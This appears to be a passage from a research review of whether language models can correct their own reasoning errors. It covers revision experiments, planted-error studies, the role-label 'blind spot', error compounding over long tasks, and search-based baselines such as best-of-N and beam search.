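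The survey's exception for tasks with very easy checks covers the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24 and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Minimal Effort*, a 2024 reply to Huang and colleagues, tries to create an easy check for tasks that lack one. Its method hides a fact from the question, adds the model's answer, and asks the model to work out the hidden fact. In the yogurt problem, one could hide the 30 days and ask how long Terry can eat two yogurts a day for $75. The result is 30 days, which matches the hidden fact, so the answer is kept. The wrong answer of $37.50 would give 15 days and so reveal the error. The paper reports gains with GPT-3.5, one of the models that Huang and colleagues had tested. This is still intrinsic self-correction, but the check uses different steps from the original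 solution and is less likely to repeat its mistake. The method only works if the answer determines some fact in the question, and many questions have no such fact.

### Newer models

Models trained to reason at length showed the first signs of improving when they reviewed their own answers. The Decoder's *Most AI models fail at self-criticism* describes RealCritic, a test that scores a critique by whether it leads to a right answer. The models tested included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and several Qwen2.5 models. Most models did worse after criticising their own work, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini improved by 3.3% on average and by 24% on college-level mathematics. According to The Decoder, every model did better when it reviewed other models' solutions, and o1-mini improved these by 15.6%. A strong reviewer can improve a weak solution by solving the problem itself, so this larger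 gain need not mean that o1-mini was better at finding other models' errors than its own.

Liu and Meng tested even newer models on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and StrategyQA, which consists of yes/no questions that require multi-step reasoning. In each round, the model saw the question, its latest answer and a request to refine it. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points in accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini did not change. All the others lost accuracy, including GPT-5, which is newer and generally stronger than o3-mini. The three models that avoided a loss all had corruption rates below 0.5%. An earlier version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help* (2026), reports a rate of about 0.2% for Opus 4.6.

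Liu and Meng describe a corruption rate of 0.5% as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful revision. This fits their models but can't be a general rule, because it mainly reflects how few errors strong models have left to repair on these tests. Under the break-even condition, a model that is 95% accurate and repairs a tenth of its errors has to keep its corruption rate below about 0.5% for revision to help. Llama-3-8B had many more errors to repair, and it gained seven points on GSM8K at a corruption rate of 8.3%.

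To test whether corruption caused the losses, Liu and Meng changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before refining it. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can lower the score by at most two points a round, so the loss must have built up over several rounds. Models that already had very low corruption rates hardly changed. Since only the prompt differed, this is good evidence that corruption caused the losses. But a gain of only 0.2 points with no corruption means that GPT-4o-mini corrected almost no wrong answers. Liu and Meng likewise think that a prompt can prevent harm, but that real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably requires training.

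A corruption rate of zero may not reflect any judgment by the model. When Zhang tested OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, it had 533 right answers both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A separate verification step returned an explicit decision to keep 869 answers. For another 432 it returned no explicit decision, and the program kept those answers by default. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, under looser rules, corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers and changed 31 of its 1,220 right answers to wrong ones. This corruption rate of 2.5% is low by most standards, but revision still caused a net loss of four right answers because Phi's initial accuracy of 92.5% was about a point above its break-even accuracy.

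Some newer systems add safeguards of this kind to the loop. *CyberCorrect* (2026) asks for small edits when an error seems minor and for a new solution from the faulty step onward when it seems severe. It returns to the previous version if the estimated severity of the errors rises, chooses the version with the lowest error score if the answer starts to alternate, and stops after three rounds. The method depends on accurate error scores, so it can still fail when errors are misjudged.

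Some recent models are still poor at judging their own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, models answered each of 86 AIME problems eight times and then chose among their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini had at least one right answer for 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one for only 41.9%. Its choices improved on a single attempt by about a third as much as perfect choices would have.

### Tasks where revision helped

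Stav and colleagues looked for tasks where self-correction should work, rather than asking whether it works in general. They tested five models: Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro (version 3 on some tests and 2.5 on others). Scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and test, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

The largest gains came on SAT, or Boolean satisfiability. A SAT problem consists of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₆ is false", and the task is to give every variable a value so that all the clauses hold. One of the problems had 19 variables and 40 clauses. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. After one round of revision, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, Haiku's from 76% to 94% and Gemini Pro's from 97% to 100%. On average, revision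 removed about two-thirds of the errors. It changed at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong, and none of Haiku's.

Results were quite different on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and on Humanity's Last Exam, where models changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong. Haiku had the highest rate, on the multiple-choice part of BBEH. Only 35% of its first answers there were right, and it changed 38% of those to wrong ones. It corrected 20% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

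To see which kinds of task benefit from revision, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 BBEH tasks for how easy an answer is to check and how much reasoning it takes to find. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means that two orderings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. Revision did not help, or made results worse, on tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film. But the largest gain, 16 points, came on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. The models had rated these below average for ease of checking. The task they rated easiest to check, completing sequences of brackets, gained only three points.

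### What the gains consist of

Two features of the design make these gains hard to interpret. Revision took two calls to the model on SAT and three on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, but Stav and colleagues compared it only with a single answer and acknowledge that they did not test majority voting. The first answer and the revision also used different prompts, and the differences varied by test. The table shows the instructions printed in the paper's appendix and the average gain across the five models, calculated from the paper's results.

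| Test | First answer | Revision | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Analyse the formula and give values | Check every clause, then correct | 17.5 points |
| BBEH, short answers | Give the exact short text or number | Critique, then "may think step by step" | 6.0 points |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Give one letter | Critique, then "may think step by step" | 1.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Reason step by step | Critique, then reason step by step | 4.0 points |

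Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no new facts about the task, but they did not give the model an equal opportunity to reason in its first answer and its revision. On BBEH, the first prompt told the model that it was a "precise short-answer engine" or had to answer with one letter. This only fixed how the response had to end, so the model could still reason first, but the prompt hardly encouraged it. A model that answers immediately and works through the problem only when it revises will improve, but the same reasoning might have given the right answer the first time. This would be consistent with the link between gains and reasoning. Zebra puzzles and time arithmetic, which both showed large gains, are difficult to do without writing out the steps.

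Added reasoning can't fully explain the gains, however. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models reasoned step by step both times, and DeepSeek and Flash Lite still gained 6.5 and 7 points. The multiple-choice part of BBEH had the smallest average gain even though its first prompt was the most restrictive. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are also inconclusive. As a reasoning model, it should depend less on a prompt that allows reasoning, but on the short-answer part of BBEH it removed 7% of its errors, compared with 4% for Haiku and 18% for DeepSeek.

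DeepSeek's gain on Humanity's Last Exam, like Mistral's smaller one, seems to come more from answering the questions again than from careful review. DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 17% of its wrong answers. At those rates, revision would lower the accuracy of any model that started above 22%.

Another possibility is that checking any answer helps, even one the model did not produce. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) proposes giving a model a random or trivial answer and asking it to verify that answer before giving its own. The idea is that checking makes the model reason backwards from the answer, which complements ordinary reasoning from the question. Any such benefit would not come from the model repairing its own work. Stav and colleagues could have separated the two effects by replacing some first answers with random ones.

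The SAT results are much more convincing. The revision prompt included a procedure for checking clauses, which the first prompt lacked, so some of the gain may come from better instructions. But a second attempt alone can't explain the gain. If a model solves a share p of the problems at the first attempt, two independent attempts with a perfect checker can solve at most 1 − (1 − p)² of them. Mistral's limit is 57%, but it reached 65% after revision. Haiku, DeepSeek and Flash Lite reached 94%, 93% and 83%, each within three points of its limit. To score that high, a model has to recognise nearly all of its right answers and solve many of the problems it had failed. The missing baseline therefore matters least here, at least when methods are compared by the number of answers they generate rather than the number of tokens.

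Three calls raised the score on the short-answer part of BBEH by 6 points, but a vote over three answers might have done as well. In the debate experiment by Huang and colleagues, such a vote raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K by 5.8 points, though that was a different model and test.

Stav and colleagues also tested three word games, where the gains were smaller and less consistent. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should point to three words on the board and away from three others. Haiku replaced its clue 99% of the time, and its score fell. In Wordle, where a player guesses a hidden five-letter word, Flash Lite changed 45% of its guesses and tripled its score. Mistral changed almost none of its guesses, but its score fell from 0.018 to 0.003, so small differences in these games can arise without any revision.

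### A wider range of methods and an open-ended task

Most of these studies test one or two ways of prompting. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves* (Tie et al.) used the 2025 benchmark CorrectBench to compare a range of self-correction methods. It found that the methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, and that combining several raises it further but is less efficient. Models that already reason well gained little and took much longer. A plain request to reason step by step, with no revision, was competitive in both accuracy and efficiency. This fits the suspicion about BBEH that a review helps partly by giving the model an occasion to reason, which a good first prompt can do more efficiently.

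Most of the tests so far have one right answer to each question, but Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, chose a task with many right answers. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people think past a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a question from an existing test. In half of the sessions the models invented questions, and in the other half they looked for suitable trick questions that already existed outside these tests.

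Only 59 of the first 256 questions, or 23%, were valid. The researchers then told the model which questions had failed, and it wrote an explanation and advice for itself and tried again. After that, 44% were valid on average. Most of this gain could have come from retrying alone, because only the failed questions were replaced and the valid ones still counted. If each new attempt had been as likely to succeed as a first one, the total would have reached 41%. Three of the four retry conditions used the model's own reflections in different forms. The fourth, which just asked for replacements, did about as well as two of them. Only a written explanation of the failure did better, and its advantage was not significant within most of the individual models.

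When a second attempt failed, it broke the same rule as the first in 85% of cases. Chance alone would have produced 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common, but the difference of about 11 points is too large to be due to chance. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a familiar riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, with the incorrect justification that the riddle was not part of any Cognitive Reflection Test. Its second attempt repeated both the riddle and the justification. Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more from reflection than the others. The grading adds some uncertainty, since three language models judged the questions and their agreement with human judges was only moderate.

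### Models, tasks and experimental design

Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from how the experiments were set up. After up to two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on the same GSM8K questions rose 2 points when a program with the true answers told it when to stop, and fell 6.5 points without that program. Adding one sentence to the first prompt turned Self-Refine's gain on the writing task into a loss. These are the clearest cases because the model and task stayed the same in each.

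Models get different results from the same review procedure. With the same neutral prompt and test, Llama-2 lost 18.5 points in a round and GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5. In Liu and Meng's experiments, o3-mini's score rose while GPT-5's fell. General ability does not predict the outcome well, partly because stronger models have fewer errors to fix and more right answers to get wrong on review, and partly because models differ in how readily they change an answer when asked to review it.

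The task matters at least as much. Haiku changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT, but changed 38% of them on multiple-choice BBEH. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. But the prompts were nearly uniform across the BBEH tasks, and results still ranged from a gain of 16 points to a loss of 4. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found that whether a model recovers from a failure depends overwhelmingly on the task.

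Huang and colleagues and Stav and colleagues reached seemingly contradictory results using different models and different tests. Where their evidence is comparable, it largely agrees. On the hard general questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the newer models were about as bad at keeping their correct answers as GPT-3.5 had been on CommonSenseQA. SAT answers are easy to check, and Kamoi and colleagues had already made an exception for such tasks. The main disagreement is over the short-answer part of BBEH, where all five models improved significantly. Adding a majority vote over three answers and a first prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning to that experiment would do much to settle it.

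## Experiments that plant errors in a model's own reasoning

When a model reviews a wrong answer and leaves it wrong, the score does not show whether the model failed to detect the error, locate it or fix it. Researchers can test these abilities separately by inserting an error into a piece of reasoning and letting the model continue, because they know where the error is and what should be there instead. They can also compare how many models respond to the same error, or how a model responds when the error is presented as its own or as someone else's.

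### Finding an error and repairing it

The study that made this distinction well known used errors a model had made itself. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five tasks, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step while sorting four words.

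Five models then had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 53%. PaLM 2, which was judging its own work, never got above 25%. When asked to judge each step separately, the models caught more errors but also reported more errors in solutions that had none.

Repair went better. Tyen and colleagues deleted the step people had marked as wrong, let PaLM 2 try up to eight times to write a different one, and had it finish the solution from there. Depending on the task, this repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and spoiled 0% to 11% of the right ones. When they picked the step at random, the same procedure repaired 5% to 22% and spoiled 7% to 16%. Knowing the location therefore roughly doubled the repairs on most tasks, and the remaining repairs came from trying again.

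Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding errors is the main bottleneck. Their numbers support this only in part, because most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the location known. The procedure also gave PaLM 2 more than a location, since it removed the faulty text and rejected identical replacements. And a known location does not remove the break-even problem. On the task with swapped objects, a correction rate of 44% and a corruption rate of 7% give a break-even accuracy of 87%. (The corruption rate is rough, as it rests on three spoiled answers out of 45.)

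Later work suggests that finding errors and correcting them are both still difficult, at least for smaller models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the first error in a mathematics solution even when they are given a correct solution. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open-weight models on more than 27,000 altered continuations. It attributes poor self-correction mainly to a failure to monitor errors while writing, but the models also solved fewer than 40% of the problems when the error was pointed out to them.

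Li's *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* appears to contradict Tyen and colleagues. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then tested them on the ones they got wrong.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first attempt | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Corrected without a hint | 17% | 27% | 29% |
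| Corrected with a location hint | 27% | 15% | 13% |

Location hints hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's abstract says instead that the hints hurt all three models. The hints were the models' own guesses about where the error was. If models are bad at finding errors, such guesses will often point to the wrong step, so the result fits what Tyen and colleagues found.

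Li calls the result in the fourth row an "accuracy-correction paradox" because the weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, while DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly, although the models themselves classified the errors. The evidence for the paradox is weak, because DeepSeek's correction rate is based on five corrections and its 95% confidence interval, from 6% to 35%, contains the rates of both other models.

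Detection and correction also seem unrelated in these results. Claude recognised a tenth of its errors and corrected nearly three times as many, presumably by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate may overstate its ability, because Li tested detection only on wrong answers, and a model that calls nearly everything wrong would score very well. When Li allowed up to three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% and Claude 61%. If a right answer in any round counts, three independent tries at their one-round rates would have given about 61% and 64%, so repeated attempts could explain most of the gain over one round.

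Even with larger samples, a comparison like Li's would be hard to interpret, because each model has different errors to correct. A model that is right 94% of the time has only the hardest problems left. Planting the same errors in every model's reasoning avoids this problem.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses planted errors to test whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. In one condition, the error is in the user's message. In the other, the same words begin the model's own response, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to correct it in its own response.

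The errors come in three levels of difficulty. The easiest set has trivial mistakes, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 wrote a mistake into solutions to GSM8K problems. The third contains errors that a language model made on competition mathematics. The table shows how often, on average, 14 models without reasoning training reached the right answer.

| Planted errors | In the user's message | In the model's own text | In its own text, followed by "Wait" |
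|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (286) | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics (1,313) | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Competition mathematics (448) | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui measures the gap with a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text)/(accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over models and sets, meaning that moving an error from the user's message into the model's own text removed nearly two-thirds of the successful corrections. This is a relative figure, so it can be large even when a model rarely corrects anything. For example, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18% of the competition errors in the user's message and 2% in its own text, which gives a blind spot of 89%.

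Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected about one of the 286 trivial errors in its own text but a quarter of the competition errors, so lack of knowledge can't explain the results on the trivial questions. One likely reason is that the model stops after "The answer is 3" because it looks like a finished response, whereas a half-finished solution requires it to go on writing. Errors in the model's own text and errors in the user's message therefore differ both in who seems to have made them and in whether the model starts a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects.

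Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to around 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. A technique called budget forcing uses "Wait" to make a reasoning model think for longer. The result is good evidence that the models could have corrected many of the errors, but weaker evidence that "Wait" would be useful in practice, because every text in the benchmark contains an error. A word that made the model doubt everything would score well on it. Measuring the corruption rate would require adding "Wait" to correct answers too, and the experiments with prompts such as "find problems with your answer" show how much damage it can do to encourage doubt indiscriminately.

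### Whether training data explains the gap

Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training examples show polished answers, so they rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight training datasets. In the five ordinary datasets, the typical example had none. In two large datasets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other.

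This count shows only a correlation, so Tsui also ran an experiment, training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model, nearly all of them on subjects other than mathematics. The model's blind spot shrank by 76% on average. On school mathematics, its accuracy with the error in its own text rose from 2% to 36%. Its accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65% to 56%, which also lowers the ratio and so accounts for part of the shrinkage. But the improvement on the model's own text was much larger than this drop, and its carrying over to mathematics suggests that the model learned a habit of correcting itself more than knowledge of a particular subject.

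The experiment shows that examples with corrections can reduce the gap, but not that their absence caused it. The new examples also differed from ordinary ones in other ways, such as the layout of the reasoning. Based on a control run, Tsui attributed a large share of the effect to the error-correcting content, though the control examples still included reasoning that considered and eliminated wrong options.

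Tsui also found that two models each have a characteristic difference in internal activity between an error from the user and the same error in the model's own text. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the "user" side, without changing any words, raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 2% to as much as 31%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activity in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

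Models trained to reason had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text. Adding "Wait" brought several ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts. Phi-4 went from 33% to 70%, while its reasoning version scored 71%. On this benchmark, much of the advantage of reasoning models seems to come from starting to reconsider at all. These results don't show whether reconsidering also finds errors the models make themselves, rather than planted ones.

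### Recovery within one response

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion with a similar experiment in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered them, for example by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The original model continued from the altered text without being asked to check it. In another condition, the altered opening came from a different model.

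| Model | GSM8K, no error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Some of the recoveries were explicit. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the planted text gave the multiplier as 1.5. Llama 3.3 calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and it had no special training for reasoning.

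Silver and colleagues therefore argue that ordinary models have a real ability to correct themselves, which reasoning training amplifies. But accuracy fell by an average of 61.6 points for the six models other than DeepSeek-R1. These results are closer to Tsui's than the two titles suggest. Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer 43% of the time in Silver and colleagues' experiment and 28% of the time with Tsui's school mathematics errors, while Qwen 2.5 72B did so 42% and 58% of the time. In both experiments, large models recovered from a sizeable minority of planted errors, or occasionally a majority, and small models recovered from very few.

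A model can reach the right final answer without noticing an error planted in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore plants an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 and grades the rest of the reasoning separately from the final answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) sorted more than 21,000 continuations by Gemma 2 9B into three groups, according to whether the model ignored the planted error and got the right answer, pointed the error out and recovered, or followed it to a wrong answer.

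On GSM8K, Gemma silently ignored the error in 94.5% of cases, pointed it out in 1.6% and followed it in 3.9%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error in 41%. To check that the tasks caused this difference, and not the kinds of error planted in them, Jia and Mu altered numbers in difficult multistep arithmetic, as they had on GSM8K. Gemma followed the error in 64.5% of cases. They conclude that the written steps barely affect the answer on easy problems, but that the model depends on them on hard ones.

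The split between ignoring an error and pointing it out is less certain. Another language model classified the responses, and rewording its instructions greatly changed the share of silent recoveries. Human annotators found that it had counted too many cases as explicit correction, but they agreed with it much more on whether the tested model had followed the error. Jia and Mu also tested a small DeepSeek model with reasoning training. It followed planted errors less often than the two ordinary models on most tasks. On the hard reasoning tasks, it followed them 17% of the time, compared with 41% for Gemma and 66% for Llama 3.1 8B.

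Silver and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B solved only 12% of GSM8K problems with an error planted in the opening of its own solution, while Jia and Mu found that the smaller Gemma 2 9B recovered from 96% of errors on the same test. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model had already solved, and changed one number or operator at various points in the solution. Silver's team had a strong model alter the opening, where an error has more of the solution left to affect. Neither study tested which of these differences matters, but the choice of planted error can evidently change the result more than the choice of model.

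### Changing who seems to have made the claim

Chat systems label each piece of text with a role, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much this label matters. In one condition, they inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own thoughts and told the model to check its reasoning. In the others, they showed the same claim again as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory block, followed by the same instruction.

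The tests covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 trials each. In ten of the 12, at least one external label made the model significantly more likely to say the claim was wrong, and the largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the false claim in its own thoughts on logic puzzles, but flagged 93% of the claims that came from a user. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of a typical label because they use the best of four versions in each combination. Nine of the 12 results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

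Showing the claim a second time also draws the model's attention to it, which could explain the increase even if the label had no effect. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own thoughts, and flagging rose by only 7 points. With Qwen2.5 72B on arithmetic, setting the claim apart with plain markers raised flagging from 17% to as much as 40%, while the memory label raised it to 70%. So part of the effect comes from making the claim stand out, and a larger part from the label. Of three warnings that the model's earlier thoughts might contain errors, two lowered the rate, and the best reached only 23%.

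In this experiment, models named and rejected the false claim more often. The accuracy of their final answers changed by no more than 17 points in either direction, and none of the changes was significant. Models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the error. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to treat something in their own thoughts as open to rejection. The data don't show that relabelling improves answers, though with 30 trials the experiment could have missed a real effect on accuracy of five or ten points.

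This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, in which moving an error to the user's message raised final accuracy on school mathematics from 18% to 88%. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues asked for an audit in every condition, including the one without an external label, whereas Tsui's models simply continued writing. The request for an audit may have been enough to make Chen's models recalculate, so that the label could only affect whether they mentioned the error.

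Silent recalculation is unreliable, though. In a test on problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5 72B adopted a false claim in 83% of trials when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, but in at most 3% when the claim was labeled as external. Adding a sentence that told the model to trust the memory block and not check it raised that 3% to 70%.

For their main results, Chen and colleagues also kept only problems on which a model had failed to correct the planted claim before anyone asked for an audit, so the figures don't show how common that failure is. Models that already flagged most errors in their own thoughts gained little, and in a small check DeepSeek-R1 flagged all of them under every label.

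### Errors that lead to more errors

An error that a model leaves uncorrected can also affect what it does next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. The model gets a list of words, each with a number, and keeps a running total of the numbers as the user names one word at a time. Nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly.

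If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps without error is p^t. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

This is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so small improvements in reliability make a large difference on long tasks. In the experiments, however, p fell as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

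Long conversations are harder for models even without earlier mistakes. To separate the effect of mistakes from that of length, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. They counted a turn as right if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically make the next turn wrong. Accuracy still fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

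Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at the hundredth turn when the history was clean, got worse as the history filled with errors. Asking models to verify their answers helped only partly, and removing earlier turns from the context worked better.

The Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, were the exception. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task successfully rather than produce a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have benefited because the system deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they start afresh each time. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which favours the second explanation. If so, the models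 stayed accurate without using or correcting those answers.

Self-conditioning is another reason to doubt that the correction and corruption rates stay constant when a method revises an answer repeatedly. Keeping all the failed attempts in context may make further failures more likely. It is unclear how large this effect would be, because Sinha's task is much simpler than most revision tasks.

### How planted errors differ from a model's own

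Planted errors are often ones the model would not have made. They may contradict a number in the question, as in the overtime problem, or appear in a calculation that the model would normally get right. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the errors they planted artificially easy to correct. Recovery can also depend on who wrote the surrounding text. QwQ recovered 66% of the time when the error was in an opening it had written itself, but only 24% of the time when another model had written the opening, apparently because the unfamiliar style kept it from starting its usual self-questioning. Experiments with borrowed text can therefore understate a model's ability to correct errors as well as overstate it.

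To check the benchmark, Tsui collected errors that small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected. When the same models saw these errors in a user's message, they corrected only 4% to 11% of them. They corrected planted errors in a user's message much more often, up to 91% of the time for trivial ones. Some of the problems were of olympiad difficulty, but leaving out the hardest sets raised the correction rate for natural errors only to between 10% and 13%. The blind spot therefore explains only a small part of the errors these models leave uncorrected. They may lack the knowledge to correct the rest.

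Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a similar gap when they used planted errors for training. They taught three small models to solve four-digit multiplications and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training rewarded the models only for recognising and correcting the errors, not for producing them.

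The models learned to recognise planted errors but mostly failed on natural ones, which came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of natural errors, compared with 99% of planted ones. In a quarter of its failures on multiplication, it repeated the same wrong step. Overall accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication, and by about 10 on Sudoku for two of the three models.

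The program that planted the errors could produce realistic ones. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the same step. For every model, it reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Planted and natural errors differed in where they occurred. A planted error can fall on any step, including many that the model would have got right, so the model's own calculation will usually give a different result. A natural error falls where the model's calculation goes wrong, so repeating the calculation is likely to produce the same error.

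Wu and colleagues think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from errors it has just made, has been more successful at producing self-correction. The explanation still needs a direct test, because they did not train any models with reinforcement learning for comparison and their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

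## Experiments with inference-time search

In search methods, the model writes many complete or partial solutions, and a program keeps some and drops the rest. This can raise accuracy even if the model never corrects a mistake. These methods are the baselines that revision has to beat with the same amount of compute, though some of them include steps that look like correction.

### How the methods work

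| Method | The model writes | The verifier scores | The program drops | Repair of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | N complete solutions | Nothing | All but the most common answer | No |
| Best-of-N | N complete solutions | Each complete solution | All but the best | No |
| Beam search | Several versions of each next step | Each partial solution | Low-scoring partial solutions | No |
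| Lookahead search | The same, plus a few steps beyond each version | The point reached by looking ahead | Low-scoring partial solutions | No |
| Sequential revision | A chain of answers, each with earlier ones in view | Nothing, or each answer in the chain | All but the last or best answer | Possible |
| Budget forcing | One reasoning trace, longer than it would otherwise be | Nothing | Only the marker that ends the reasoning | Possible |

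Snell and colleagues combined majority voting with best-of-N by adding up the verifier's scores for all solutions that end in the same answer. Three solutions ending in $24 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 would then beat one ending in $18 with a score of 0.9.

Beam search scores solutions while the model is still writing them. In Snell and colleagues' version, with a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 first steps. The program keeps the four with the highest scores, and the model writes four different second steps for each, which makes 16 partial solutions again. This continues until the solutions end or 40 rounds have passed, and the program then chooses among the final answers as in best-of-N. The program never returns to a partial solution it has discarded, and the earlier steps in the ones it keeps don't change.

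To evaluate a candidate step, lookahead search has the model continue from it for up to k more steps with greedy decoding, then uses the verifier's score at the end of that continuation. Snell and colleagues count this as k + 1 times the compute of beam search. They describe lookahead search as a simplified form of Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration.

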